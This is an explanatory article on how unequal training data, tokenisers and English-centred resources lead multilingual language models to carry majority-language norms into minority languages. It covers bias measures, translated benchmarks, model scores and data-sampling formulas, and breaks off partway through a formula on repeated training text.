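# Majority-language bias in multilingual language models and its effects on minority languages

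## Languages, training text and multilingual models

A multilingual language model learns many languages at once from a large body of text and can then write in them or translate between them. Most of that text is in a few languages, especially English, and the model can carry over patterns from those languages when it writes in another. Swahili, for example, has different words for raw and cooked rice, where English has only "rice". Bella, Helm and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity*, report that machine translation turned "This rice is tasty" into *Mchele huu ni kitamu*, which is well-formed Swahili but means "This raw rice is tasty".

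Majority-language bias is a model's tendency to apply the forms, meanings or norms of a majority language when it works in another language. The majority language is usually English, but it can also be a larger neighbour, as Finnish is to Northern Sámi. This bias is different from poor fluency. A model that has seen little Swahili may get endings wrong or invent words, and any speaker will notice. The rice sentence has no such error, but it follows English in not distinguishing raw rice from cooked, so a reader who never saw the English original will take it to mean that someone eats raw rice. The bias affects grammar and phrasing, idioms and proverbs, translation, and the culture that a model assumes when a question doesn't specify one.

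### How a model learns from text

Training consists of predicting the next piece of text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and training compares those probabilities with the token that does follow. The quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, has this form in Xu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Multilingual Large Language Models*:

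L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model assigned to that token, and the sum runs over all positions in the text. A position adds 0.69 to the loss if the model assigned the true token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it assigned one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that the loss falls a little. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. To generate text, the model picks a token from its predictions, adds it to the text and predicts again.

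The formula does not refer to grammar, meaning or even the language of the text. A model continues a Greek sentence in Greek because the words that follow Greek in its training text are mostly Greek.

A tokeniser is the program that splits text into units called tokens, and developers fix its vocabulary before training begins. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes, merges the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 units for the 24 official languages of the European Union and 11 others, and the Swiss model in *Apertus* (2025) has 131,072. Strings that are frequent in the sample become single tokens, while words from a language that is rare in the sample stay split into fragments, so the same sentence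 takes more tokens and more computation in that language.

Developers can measure this inequality with a Gini coefficient, the statistic that economists use for unequal incomes. The Apertus team calculated one for each of four existing tokenisers, based on the number of tokens each needed for test sentences in 55 languages, and adopted the tokeniser with the lowest value. The choice of tokeniser also affects how much of each language a model trains on. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared each language's share of the documents drawn from a fixed mix of sources with its share of the text that the model trained on. With a tokeniser built from English alone, Tamil's share of the training text was 41% below its share of the documents. Even with tokenisers built from a balanced sample, the deviations ranged from 23% below for Hungarian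 to 38% above for Chinese.

A multilingual model processes text in all its languages with the same parameters. Of EuroLLM-22B's 22.6 billion parameters, about 1.5 billion represent vocabulary entries at the input and output. The other 21 billion serve all 35 languages, with none set aside for Irish or Maltese. Some newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters, but the languages still share one model.

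Multilingual models are built so that a language with little training text can benefit from what the model learns from a related language with a lot, since the two may share vocabulary and structure. Researchers call the limit to this benefit the curse of multilinguality. Xu and colleagues write that adding languages helps those with little text up to a point, after which performance declines overall. Adding languages also reduces each one's share of the training text. In the training mixes of *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), English makes up 19.4% of the sampled text with 12 languages, 9.9% with 50 and 5.7% with 200, where an equal split would give it 0.5%.

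### How much text each language has

People speak roughly 7,000 languages. Training text comes mainly from the web, usually through Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages for anyone to use. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English was the primary language of 40.6% of pages in the July 2026 crawl. Turkish had 1.3%, and Persian and Arabic had 0.7% each.

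Estimates of English's share of the web vary with the source and with what is counted. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts websites, whatever their size, and had English at 49.5% in mid-August 2026. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at 20% of web pages and Chinese at almost the same share. The table compares these figures with the shares of crawled pages and of the world's speakers in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). All figures are percentages.

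| Language | Common Crawl pages | Websites, W3Techs | Web pages, OBDILCI | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 49.5 | 20.1 | 18.5 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 14.3 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| German | 5.7 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| French | 4.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

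The OBDILCI figures, some of which are estimates, are close to the shares of speakers, but the other two counts are not. German's share of crawled pages is more than three times its share of speakers, while Arabic's is about a sixth of its share of speakers. It is unclear which count best describes the web, but the crawl matters most for language models because developers train on what the crawler collected. Common Crawl considers English overrepresented in its archive and began a project in December 2024 to find more pages in other languages.

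Most languages do not appear in such statistics. The language detector Common Crawl uses can identify 160 languages, so it cannot correctly label pages in the thousands of others.

A training mix differs further from the web because developers filter and weight the crawl and add other material, such as computer code. The companies behind most leading models disclose little about their mixes. Xu and colleagues put English at 92.1% and Chinese at 0.16% of the training text of ChatGPT, released in 2022. Developers who publish their mixes tend to be those who set out to serve many languages, so the published shares of English are probably lower than is typical.

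Apertus is the broadest of these, with text in 1,811 languages, but it still leaves out more than 5,000. Web text in languages other than English makes up about 41% of the tokens in its first training stage and about a third in the final stage, for which the developers kept only their best material. A newer version appeared in 2026, but it continues the training of the old one, according to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. Of the 17 trillion tokens used to train the larger model, 15 trillion come from the original run.

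*MrBERT* (2026) reports the number of training tokens in each language. The model is an encoder, which analyses text rather than generating it, but its mix of languages is typical. English accounts for 4.12 trillion of the 6.11 trillion tokens, or 67%, followed by Spanish with 524 billion. Greek has 53 billion, Welsh 0.95 billion and Irish 0.64 billion, which is about 6,500 English tokens for each Irish one.

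After this first phase, developers train a model further on example requests and good answers, and this data is also imbalanced. The collection for EuroLLM-22B has about 10.6 million examples. English accounts for 60% of it and all other languages together for 20%; the rest is code, mathematics and science.

### Classes of language resources

Researchers often sort languages by a scale from 0 to 5 that comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. For each language, they measured unlabelled text by counting Wikipedia pages, and labelled data by counting datasets in two large catalogues, regardless of size. Labelled data is text or speech to which people have added information for a task, such as marking every personal name. They then plotted one count against the other and drew boundaries around the clusters that appeared, so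 no fixed number of pages moves a language up a class.

| Class | Data available | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none | 2,191 | Warlpiri, Dahalo |
| 1 | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | 222 | Navajo, Greenlandic, Breton |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | Irish, Zulu, Swahili |
| 3 | Much unlabelled text, too little labelled data | 28 | Hebrew, Indonesian |
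| 4 | Unlabelled text near the level of class 5, less labelled data | 18 | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Plenty of both | 7 | English, Spanish, Japanese |

English is in class 5. Greek belongs in class 3 because it has a national state, an active web presence and tens of billions of tokens in a training mix like MrBERT's, but far fewer labelled datasets than German or French. Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan with at least 40 million speakers, belongs in class 1. Its Wikipedia had about 17,000 articles in early 2023, compared with 6.6 million in English.

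The languages at the top also represent the variety of human languages poorly. Joshi and colleagues used a database of grammatical features, such as the order of verb and object or the ways of forming a negative, to list the values that each feature can take. Of 1,139 such values, 549 occur in languages of classes 0 to 2 but in none of classes 3 to 5, so nearly half are missing from the training text of a model trained only on well-resourced languages.

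The scale is useful but crude. It dates from 2020, and its counts depend on which catalogues are used. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) compared several and found that Wikipedia had at least some coverage of every category of language, even extinct ones, while the collections of annotated data covered far fewer. A single number also does not show which kinds of data a language lacks. Mortazavi and colleagues make this case for Persian, which people often describe as low-resource although one published collection alone holds 72.9 billion tokens. Persian lacks labelled data for particular tasks and specialist fields, a gap that more web text would not fill.

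### Minority languages and low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text. A widely used definition, quoted in *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023), adds other signs, including the lack of a stable spelling, electronic dictionaries and trained linguists. None of these depends on how many people speak the language. A minority language, by contrast, has far fewer speakers or far less power than the majority language spoken alongside it. The two terms are easy to confuse because they often apply to the same language.

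Bella and colleagues show that a language with many speakers can have little text online. In February 2023 the Wikipedia in Breton, a language of north-western France with about 200,000 speakers, had 78,361 articles, while the one in Swahili, with 80 million speakers, had 76,417. Breton therefore had about 400 times as many articles per speaker. Scottish Gaelic, with 50,000 speakers, had nearly as many articles as Pashto. Bella and colleagues attribute this to the public money and university attention that small languages in rich countries receive, even while their speakers decline in number. Swahili is a trade language across much of East Africa, and its speakers are hardly a disempowered minority, but little of what they say and write reaches the web.

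Article counts are a rough guide, since some Wikipedias contain poor machine translations. Even so, languages with little training text differ in how many speakers they have, and this affects what to expect of a remedy. More Swahili text may exist and only need collecting, while Breton's 200,000 speakers can produce only a limited amount.

### Parallel data and translation scores

Training a model to translate requires parallel data, text in which each sentence is paired with its translation. Much of it comes from institutions that publish in several languages. The sources for EuroLLM-22B include European Parliament proceedings, European Medicines Agency documents, the Bible and menu text from free software. Every sentence pair has English on one side, so the parallel data includes Greek-English and Irish-English pairs but no Greek-Irish pairs.

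Parallel text also serves to grade translations. A person translates a set of test sentences, and a program measures how much the machine's version overlaps with this reference. The oldest score still in wide use, BLEU, looks at runs of one, two, three and four words and finds what fraction of the machine's runs also occur in the reference. With p₁ to p₄ for these four fractions,

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^¼

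where B is a penalty, at most 1, for output that is shorter than the reference. The score runs from 0 to 100. A newer score, chrF, has the same range but compares runs of characters, usually up to six, and takes account both of how much of the output is in the reference and of how much of the reference is in the output. It is fairer to languages such as Greek or Finnish, in which a word changes its ending with its role in the sentence. The right word with the wrong ending earns nothing from BLEU and partial credit from chrF.

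Both scores measure overlap in form, and Bella and colleagues object that BLEU does not measure whether the meaning is the same. If a human reference for the rice sentence differed from the machine translation only in the word for rice, three of the four words would match. Using the word for raw rice would then lower the BLEU score no more than using a harmless synonym in the same place.

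## What counts as majority-language bias and how it is measured

Researchers use "bias" for several faults, so anyone measuring majority-language bias must first decide which one to count. A system may work less well in some languages, its design may favour one language, or it may write fluent text that follows another language's norms. Kinship words can illustrate all three. English has one everyday word for a brother, while Hungarian speakers usually choose between *báty*, an elder brother, and *öcs*, a younger one.

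### Performance, design and carried-over norms

Lower performance in a language, such as misunderstanding a sentence that contains *öcs*, usually comes from too little training text in that language. The mistakes need not resemble English or any other language.

A preference for some languages that is built into a system's design is harder to remove than a shortage of data. Suppose a multilingual dictionary files every word under an English meaning. The Hungarian words *báty* (older brother) and *öcs* (younger brother) then both go under "brother", and the difference between them is lost however many Hungarian words the editors add. Bella and colleagues distinguish the two problems by how they can be fixed, since more or better data can make up for a shortage but a structural limit requires a new design. They also blame habits of software development. Many programs strip accents from text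 before processing it, which does little harm in English but in Hungarian turns *kór* (disease) into *kor* (age).

Majority-language bias, in the strict sense, occurs when a model carries the norms of a majority language into fluent text in another language. Bella and colleagues report that leading translation systems translated "My brother is three years younger than me" into Hungarian using *bátyám*, which means "my elder brother". The resulting sentence is grammatical but contradicts itself, even though Hungarian has a word for "younger brother". The contradiction makes the error easy to notice, but if the systems had used *bátyám* to translate "My brother lives in Budapest", a Hungarian reader would have had no reason to doubt that the brother was the elder one.

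These faults often share a cause, but any of them can occur alone, so a test of one is weak evidence about another. A model can answer exam questions in Spanish almost as well as in English and still phrase its Spanish like English. It can also write broken Yoruba that follows no English pattern.

### Wrong-language answers and social stereotypes

Sometimes a model answers in the wrong language. *ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025), a vocabulary test for language models, gives an example in which the model was asked for the Basque word for "win" and answered *ganar*, which is Spanish. In another example, the model was asked to translate into Kikuyu, a language of central Kenya, and wrote in Swahili, the country's national language. In both cases the model replaced the requested language with a larger neighbouring one. A language-identification program can catch this fault, but it would not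 flag the Hungarian sentence about the brother.

Most research on bias in language models concerns stereotypes. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025), a survey of 106 articles, defines social bias as inequality in models' outputs or performance when the input relates to different social groups. A model that assumes nurses are women has this bias, even when it expresses the assumption in idiomatic Hungarian.

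The categories overlap. Speakers of a language are a social group, so worse service for them also fits the definition of social bias. A single error can also involve both kinds of bias. French and Italian have separate words for male and female cousins, but English does not. Bella and colleagues describe a French sentence about a female cousin that was translated into Italian through English and ended up referring to a male cousin. The distinction was lost in the English version, and choosing the male form in Italian was a gender bias.

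### The definition and coefficient of Bella and colleagues

Bella and colleagues call uneven performance across languages under similar test conditions "language modelling bias". They use "language modelling" broadly, for any software that represents language, including dictionaries and translators. In their formal definition, a technology has the bias if it supports two languages A and B and performs some operation o for which

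Perf(o(U_A)) ≫ Perf(o(U_B))

U_A is a set of utterances in language A, U_B is a set of analogous utterances in language B, and ≫ means "distinctly better than". Perf stands for performance. Its measure is open by design and can be the share of correct answers, a translation score or the distance between a translation and the right meaning.

To put a number on the bias, they use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean:

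b = σ / μ, where σ = √( Σ (Pᵢ − μ)² / (N − 1) )

Pᵢ is the performance in language i, N is the number of languages and μ is the mean performance. If a system performs equally well in every language, b is 0. Dividing by the mean removes the unit of measurement, so b is the same whether a test is scored from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

Their worked case uses an earlier study in which Google Translate translated 50 English sentences with kinship terms into Russian, Japanese, Korean, Hungarian and Mongolian. The sentences came from the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. For each kinship word in the output, the researchers measured the distance between its meaning and the correct one in a hierarchy of concepts, going through the nearest broader concept that covers both. A distance of 0 means the word is correct. The mean distance over the five languages is 0.76.

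| Language | Average distance | Difference from mean | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.34 | −0.42 | 0.1764 |
| Japanese | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.1444 |
| Korean | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.0196 |
| Hungarian | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.0900 |
| Mongolian | 1.12 | 0.36 | 0.1296 |

The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.56. Dividing by N − 1 = 4 gives 0.14, whose square root is 0.374. Dividing this by the mean of 0.76 gives a bias of 0.49, so the scores typically differ from the mean by about half its value. Mongolian, the worst case, has a distance more than three times that of Russian. The translator picks the wrong word partly because it relies on how often each word appears in its training text.

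### Scores for lexical databases and language models

Translation software can draw on lexical databases, which link words in many languages by their meanings. Bella and colleagues tested four of these databases against a reference set of 32 concepts from domains in which languages differ, such as kinship and food. The set covers nine languages, from English and French to Tamil and Mongolian, and contains 160 words and 128 gaps where a language has no word for the concept. They scored each database by the share of correct links between languages that its structure can express, whether or not anyone has entered them, so the score measures only the database's design and is unaffected by missing data.

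| Database | Source of its concepts | Links it can express | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Multilingual Wordnet | English words | 49–68% | 0.120 |
| IndoWordNet | Hindi words | 59–76% | 0.079 |
| BabelNet | No single language | 77–83% | 0.031 |
| Open Multilingual Wordnet, version 2 | No single language | 86–92% | 0.023 |

The first Open Multilingual Wordnet could express 68% of the links for English but only about half for the Asian languages, because every concept in it had to be the meaning of an English word. Its successor dropped that requirement, and coverage rose for all nine languages while the coefficient fell by four fifths. In IndoWordNet, where Hindi is the hub, the Indian languages did best. The advantage therefore comes from being the hub, not from any special property of English.

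Bella and colleagues work on a fifth database, the Universal Knowledge Core, whose coefficient on the same data is exactly zero, a perfect score. They expected this because they designed it to record gaps and language-specific concepts. They acknowledge that its concept network grew out of an English one and still reflects an Anglo-Saxon view of the world, and that only 7% of its vocabularies have more than 1,000 words. The score also covers only 32 concepts, so the database could still have a good deal of bias elsewhere.

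For language models, Bella and colleagues used published accuracy figures from a question-answering test in 12 languages. The coefficient was 0.22 for mT5, an older Google model, and ranged from 0.31 to 0.08 across three sizes of Google's PaLM, with the largest size lowest. It was 0.05 for PaLM-2, a later and stronger model. These values depend largely on training data, as Bella and colleagues point out, and do not isolate the effect of the models' design.

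### Limits of the coefficient

The coefficient doesn't show which language does better. A translator that worked best into Mongolian and worst into Russian, with the same five distances in reverse, would also get 0.49. Readers therefore also need the scores for each language, which Bella and colleagues list alongside the coefficient.

They concede that every technology would count as biased if their definition were applied without conditions, because none performs equally well in any two languages. They respond partly by restricting the definition to structural limits. They also argue that all knowledge and data reflect some point of view, so an unbiased system is an illusory goal. In their view, the bias that matters is the kind that harms groups already at a disadvantage, and much of the moral case against bias builds on that idea. This position is reasonable, but it means that a measured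 difference is not enough to identify a problem. Someone must also judge whether the difference is large enough to count as "distinctly better" and whether the people it disadvantages are vulnerable.

A system's design and its training data also both affect its output. Bella and colleagues recommend choosing test sentences carefully and retraining the system on equal amounts of text in each language. Other researchers have built artificial languages that differ in a single grammatical feature, such as word order, so that any gap must come from the type of model. Outsiders can't use either method on a commercial system, because only its developer can retrain it. For the models that most people use, a coefficient therefore reflects the combined effects of design and data.

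The coefficient also depends on whether performance is measured by successes or errors. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly in one language and 90% in another, the coefficient is 0.04. If the same results are expressed as error rates of 5% and 10%, it is 0.47. Google Translate's 0.49 is based on a measure of error and the databases' figures on a measure of success, so they don't show that the translator is four times as biased as the first Open Multilingual Wordnet. Bella and colleagues offer the 0.49 only for comparison with other translators.

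The coefficient's main weakness for detecting majority-language bias in the narrower sense is that it captures only differences between languages. If a model carried English norms into Hungarian, Korean and Mongolian to exactly the same degree, the coefficient over those three languages would be zero. Detecting the bias requires comparing the model's output with what native speakers of each language would write, and using a performance measure that reflects meaning, as the kinship distances do.

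### Tests translated from English

A fair comparison between languages needs similar questions in each, and the cheapest way to get them is to translate an English test. The test most often translated is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. Translation introduces errors, and a model that gets a mistranslated question wrong looks weaker in the language than it is.

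In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) estimated how much translation errors affect evaluations based on five English tests that DeepL translated into 20 official languages of the European Union. Some errors change the question. A French item on moral judgement translates "Wrong" as *Faux*, which means "factually false". A Danish physics question is about the shorter stopping time, while the original was about distance. A Slovene arithmetic problem changes feet to metres, which makes the expected answer incorrect.

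For the estimate they used three of the tests and eight language models. Other language models marked the translation errors, and Thellmann and colleagues then fitted this equation:

Pr(correct) = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C)

T, S and E are each either 1 or 0. T is 1 if the translation contains an error, S is 1 if the English original was already flawed, and E is 1 if the model solved the question in English. Including E matters because a hard question may be hard in every language. C adjusts for the language, the test and the model, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability.

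When a translation contained an error, models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly, depending on which annotator model had marked the errors. Among questions that the tested model could solve in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. GPT-5.2, the annotator that agreed best with professional translators, marked at least one error in 63% of cases, with an average drop of 6.76 points. Multiplying the two gives an overall loss of about 4.3 points. The ranking of the eight tested models hardly changed when Thellmann and colleagues removed the estimated effect, so translated tests can still show which model is better.

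The study is correlational, and sentences that are hard to translate may also be hard to answer for other reasons. Even GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with the human translators about where the errors were. But the effect was clearly negative with all four annotators, and a specialised program for assessing translations gave a result in the same direction.

In earlier work cited by Thellmann and colleagues, machine-translated tests also seemed to overstate what models can do, especially in low-resource languages. One likely reason is that machine translation stays close to the English wording, which suits a model trained mostly on English. Translation also leaves the content unchanged. MMLU includes questions on American law and history, so even a flawless Igbo translation of them tests knowledge of the United States. A model that assumed American law whenever someone asked a legal question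 in Igbo would do well on the law questions.

Stereotype tests written in English can also fail in other languages and cultures. Gamboa and colleagues describe test sentences about star quarterbacks, who mean little outside the United States. They also describe sentence pairs that differ only in "he" and "she", which become identical in Finnish because it has one pronoun for both. Some researchers replace such items or write new ones with local people. However, of the 124 tests in their survey, 14 showed no attention to culture. Another 65 involved local annotators or experts, but the test developers did not record what those people changed or why.

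### Comparison with native speakers

A low score in a language can mean that the model is weak in that language or that the test is harder in it. Giving the same test to native speakers helps distinguish the two, though few studies do this. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 with 480 native speakers, 40 for each of 12 languages.

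The test has 40 short scenarios, each with a yes-or-no question. In one, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The words are common, but the reader has to keep track of who did what to whom. Linguists adapted the English items into their native languages and changed a verb where a literal version would have been ungrammatical. Every person and every model answered each question three times, and each model went through the whole test 40 times per language. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct answers.

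| Language | Humans | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Chinese | 97 | 89 | 86 | 73 |
| German | 94 | 87 | 82 | 88 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Russian | 97 | 81 | 91 | 90 |
| Turkish | 96 | 78 | 85 | 88 |
| Arabic | 95 | 77 | 79 | 74 |
| Dutch | 95 | 77 | 89 | 85 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
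| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

Humans scored between 94% and 98% in all 12 languages, so the test is about equally easy in each. Japanese speakers scored highest, while the models did little better than chance in Japanese, so the Japanese version of the test does not explain the models' low scores. Applying Bella and colleagues' coefficient to the table gives 0.015 for the humans, 0.12 for GPT-4o, 0.13 for Grok-3 and 0.16 for DeepSeek-V3, so almost all the unevenness comes from the models rather than the test.

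English was not the best language for any of the models. It came sixth for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3, and for Grok-3 it was among the top five languages, whose scores did not differ significantly. GPT-4o scored ten points higher in Catalan, a minority language in Spain, than in English. A language's similarity to Spanish predicted the models' accuracy better than its similarity to English did, which may explain Catalan's good result. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that tokenisers may split Romance languages more efficiently, but did not test this.

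The finding counts against the common assumption that models' comprehension is best in English and declines with a language's distance from English. It has less bearing on majority-language bias, because a yes-or-no answer contains no phrasing or idiom that could follow English. A model may interpret a Catalan question perfectly and still reply in Catalan patterned on Spanish. The test also covers a narrow range of sentence types, and stronger models have since replaced all three of those tested.

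### Vocabulary in 2,700 languages

Twelve languages are a small sample, and even broad translation tests cover only two or three hundred. ChiKhaPo covers 2,746 by testing single words, since dictionaries exist even where parallel sentences do not. A model translates words from a language into English to measure comprehension, and from English into the language to measure production. A program accepts any translation in the dictionary and allows for different word endings.

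Chang and Bafna tested six open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The best averages were 14.0% into English and 3.6% from English, both achieved by Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B. Its averages were 29.3% and 19.1% for Indo-European languages, the family that includes most languages of Europe and northern India, but 11.2% and 1.4% for the Atlantic-Congo languages of Africa. So these models recognised some words in many languages but could barely write in them.

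Part of the shortfall comes from the test. Its main dictionary source contains errors for many languages, and the test counts correct synonyms as wrong if the dictionary lacks them. Single words are also harder to translate without context. With whole sentences in 211 languages, the best model produced 65.6% of the expected words when translating into English and 35.9% when translating from it. Still, word scores correlated closely with BLEU scores in the languages that had both, so they are a useful substitute where no parallel sentences exist. The six models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so their results do not indicate how the leading models would do.

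ChiKhaPo measures whether a model performs worse in a language, but it cannot detect norms carried over from a majority language, because English is one side of every word pair and any listed equivalent is accepted. A model that always translated "rice" into Swahili as *mchele*, which means uncooked rice, would get full marks for that word if the dictionary listed it.

### Scores of leading models

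Developers usually publish results on translated knowledge tests. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives figures by language for three of the company's 2025 models, on MMLU questions that professionals translated into 14 languages. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score.

| Language | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.1 | 98.2 | 96.4 |
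| German | 97.7 | 97.0 | 94.3 |
| Arabic | 97.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 |
| Hindi | 96.8 | 96.7 | 92.4 |
| Bengali | 95.7 | 95.4 | 90.4 |
| Swahili | 89.8 | 91.1 | 78.3 |
| Yoruba | 80.3 | 79.7 | 52.7 |

The two larger models scored only 2 to 5% lower in most languages than in English, about 10% lower in Swahili and 20% lower in Yoruba. Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, lost almost half its English score in Yoruba. This matters because people and organisations with little money are more likely to use the cheaper model. For the bigger languages, the gap is no larger than the 4.3 points that Thellmann and colleagues associate with translation errors, so a machine-translated test could not have measured it reliably.

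Across all 15 languages, including English, the coefficient is 0.05 for Opus 4.1 and 0.13 for Haiku 4.5. A value of 0.05 suggests near equality, which is a fair description of 13 of the languages. The coefficient stays low because Yoruba is only one of the 15, and a list with more African languages would raise it.

Anthropic reports average scores for its 2026 models. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model answered 94.0% of questions correctly on Global MMLU, a version of the MMLU test that covers 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Its makers hired professionals to check and correct translations. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, scored 89.0%. On MILU, which tests culturally specific knowledge in ten Indian languages and English, Fable 5.1 scored 93.0%.

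These averages limit how large a general gap between English and the other languages can be. Even if Fable 5.1 had a perfect score in English, the other 41 languages would trail it by only about 6 points on average. A single language could still be far behind, because 41 languages at 95% and one at 53% would give the same average. Anthropic notes in the card that the quality of the model's output varies by language.

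Knowledge tests also measure only whether a model picks the right option, and its grammar may be weaker. TrainAI's *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026) reports results from a test that linguists designed for 30 languages, with leading models scoring below 50% in some of them. It is a press release aimed at companies choosing a model, so it carries less weight than the published studies. But the test covers the models' command of the language itself, which multiple-choice questions leave largely untested even when a model scores 94%.

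## How unequal and machine-translated training data produces the bias

Models do worst in the languages with the least training text. A model trained on little Swahili writes Swahili that follows English, instead of making random mistakes, mainly because it fills gaps in its training data with patterns from languages that have more text. Developers' attempts to correct the imbalance also have side effects. Much of the text in small languages is machine-translated, so a model can learn English patterns even from pages that appear to be in Greenlandic.

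### Thin evidence

Because all languages share the same parameters, training on English also changes a model's predictions in Swahili. Statisticians do something similar, called smoothing, when they have few observations. They combine the observations with a value they expected beforehand, and the expected value counts for more when the observations are few. The same formula can serve as a toy model of a multilingual system:

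estimate = (k + m × q) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of relevant minority-language examples in the system's training data, and k is the number of those that contain a given form. The rate at which the form occurs in the majority language is q, and the prior weight m is the number of minority-language examples that would count as much as the majority-language pattern.

Suppose both languages let speakers state or omit a subject pronoun, and speakers state it 90% of the time in the majority language and 20% of the time in the minority language. With a prior weight of 1,000, the estimates are as follows.

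| Minority-language examples | Examples with the pronoun | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 21% |

After 100 examples, the system would include the pronoun about four times as often as speakers do. Every sentence would still be grammatical, so this is majority-language bias in the strict sense and not poor fluency. If the minority language did not allow the pronoun, the same borrowing would produce grammatical errors.

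The numbers are invented, and a neural network has no single prior weight. How much it borrows probably varies from one construction to the next. But real models do borrow, and researchers have measured it. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters and looked for an equation that would predict the loss in each language. Leaving aside repeated text, their best equation measures the text available for a language like this:

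D_eff = D_t + Σ τᵢDᵢ + τ_other D_other

D_t is the amount of text in the language itself, each Dᵢ is the amount in one of three other languages that often appear in the same training mixes, and D_other is the amount in all remaining languages. The weights τ set how much a token of another language counts. An equation that used only D_t accounted for 70% of the variation in loss among multilingual models, and adding the other languages raised this to 98%. Text in one language can therefore partly replace text in another. However, the loss does not measure whether the patterns a model learns from other languages are right for this one. English text can improve a model's predictions of Swahili overall, while the model still follows English where the two languages differ.

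The best substitute depends on how little text a language has. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models on groups of Slavic and Cyrillic-script languages together with a large amount of English, Russian or both. English and Russian helped the smaller languages about equally when they made up no more than half of the training text. At 60% and above, when little was left for the others, Russian helped slightly more. Combining the two gave the best results. A close relative therefore seems to matter most when a language has the least text, as with Northern Sámi and its relative Finnish.

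Evidence for most languages will remain scarce for some time. The Stanford HAI white paper *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* counts over 6,000 living languages that mainstream devices, browsers and applications do not support. People who can't easily type their language produce little text in it for anyone to collect.

### Sampling and repetition

Developers can give a small language more training than its share of the text would provide. The usual method draws documents from language i with probability

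pᵢ = nᵢ^α / Σ nⱼ^α

where nᵢ is the number of documents in that language and the sum runs over all languages. If the exponent α is 1, each language gets its natural share, and if α is 0, all languages get the same. Some researchers state a temperature instead, which is 1/α, so a temperature of 3.3 corresponds to an α of about 0.3. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* also used 0.3.

Take three languages with 1,000,000, 10,000 and 100 documents, and keep the total number of draws at 1,010,100, the number of documents there are.

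| α | Largest language | Middle language | Smallest language | Times each document in the smallest is seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.99% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 91 |
| 0.3 | 76.1% | 19.1% | 4.8% | 485 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3,367 |

Setting α to 0.3 raises the smallest language's share of training from 0.01% to 4.8%, but the model then trains on each of that language's 100 documents about 485 times. The largest language gets only enough draws to cover about three quarters of its documents.

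Repeated text is worth less than new text. Longpre and colleagues represent this with a formula in which the first pass over a language's U tokens counts in full and later passes count for less and less. For D tokens of training, where D is larger than U, the effective amount is

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

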